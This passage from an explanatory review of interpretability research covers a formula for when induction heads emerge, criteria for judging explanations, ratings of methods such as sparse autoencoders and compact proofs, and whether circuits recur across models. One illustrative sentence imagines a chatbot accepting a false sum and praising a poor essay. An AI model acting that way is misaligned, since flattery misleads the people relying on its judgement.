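where B is the number of passages the model reads between one update of its weights and the next, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of passages multiplies this by 2^0.63, or about 1.5.

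The formula fits models with 50 million to 7 billion weights very closely (a correlation of 0.986), and model size makes no significant difference. It does more than summarise Aoyama and colleagues' observations, because it applies to models that nobody has trained yet and they varied B and C themselves. It has limits, however, since induction heads never formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter.

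Like Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits, this formula predicts without explaining. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) have begun to supply a theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. For a simplified model and task, they prove that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and they observe that three of these account for the induction head. But in their setting the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, while Aoyama and colleagues found that longer passages reduce the number of updates required. The settings differ too much for these results to contradict each other, but the mismatch does mean that the formula still lacks a derivation.

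Such laws are rare in the field. *Evaluating Explanations* draws on several philosophical traditions to list the virtues that make one explanation better than another. Some are familiar, such as accuracy, simplicity, success with new data and the use of general laws. Two others need more introduction:

- **Co-explanation** is the extent to which an explanation accounts for several observations together. Suppose a chatbot accepts a false sum and praises a poor essay, and an explanation gives each a probability of 0.5. If it treats them as unrelated, the probability of both is 0.25. If it implies that they always occur together, the probability is 0.5. The second explanation gains log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.
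- An explanation is **hard to vary** if any small change makes it less accurate or needlessly complex. One that people can easily adjust to fit any result lacks this virtue.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods by how well each takes these virtues into account. The simplest, clustering, groups similar inputs or activations and uses a typical member to represent each group. Two of their criteria are directly relevant to whether classifying a phenomenon explains it.

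| Method | Identifying causes | Using general laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering | Poor | Poor |
| Sparse autoencoders | Moderate | Poor |
| Circuits | Good | Poor |
| Compact proofs | Good | Moderate |

Clustering makes testable predictions but does not trace how the network reaches its output. Researchers can enlarge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or allow more active latents with little justification, which makes the explanation easy to vary. Circuits identify causes, but researchers usually study them one at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Compact proofs directly favour explanations that are accurate and simple.

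The ratings are the judgement of two people, one of whom, Jaburi, also worked on the compact proofs for group operations. Compact proofs can also test explanations from other methods, so they are not quite a rival to circuits. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees from them for much larger models.

The low marks for laws are harder to dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether listing all the features in a model differs much from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. They also quote the writer Adam Shimi's reply that every science begins with somebody "just cataloguing rocks". They accept this, but add that somebody eventually has to build a theory.

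The induction head supports the reply. Aoyama and colleagues could look for a formula only because earlier researchers had identified a type of head and agreed on a way to measure it. A catalogue is less useful if its entries depend on arbitrary choices, and dictionaries of different sizes often split the same feature into different numbers of latents. Williams and colleagues think this need not be a defect. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which division is the true one, and researchers might likewise divide a network one way to control its outputs and another way to detect deception. On that view, we should judge a catalogue by the predictions and interventions it makes possible.

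### Whether the same circuits recur

A law about a type of circuit is useful only if the circuit turns up in more than one model. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of universality, the idea that the same circuits turn up in different models. Under strong universality, models trained in similar ways all develop the same features and circuits, while under the weak version they share the same principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

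Induction heads are among the best evidence for the strong version. Olsson and colleagues found them in language models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in each of eight small public models, the best head gave between 87 and 98 per cent of its attention to the right token, whereas a random head would give it about 1 per cent. Curve detectors also appear in many image networks.

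However, the same type of head can matter more in some models than in others. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that removing the single best induction head made copying significantly worse in three models but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 family, where other heads may have taken over. Model size also matters. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads contributed about as much as function-vector heads to learning from examples, unlike in the larger models. A developer who finds an induction head in a new model can expect it to copy, but has to test what else in that model depends on it.

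Results from the group networks also support the weak version. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks consistently used matrices. The choice of matrices, their number and the order in which they appeared varied between training runs, and the researchers called these details arbitrary.

Wu and colleagues later found that networks more often learn the sets of matrices that shuffle fewer points. For example, two of the possible sets are the same size, yet networks learn one much more often. Its matrices shuffle five points, so a complete circuit for it needs at least 5² = 25 neurons. The other set shuffles at least ten points, so its circuit needs at least 100. Nobody can predict which matrices a particular network will use, but this generalisation shows which are more likely, and the mechanism suggests why.
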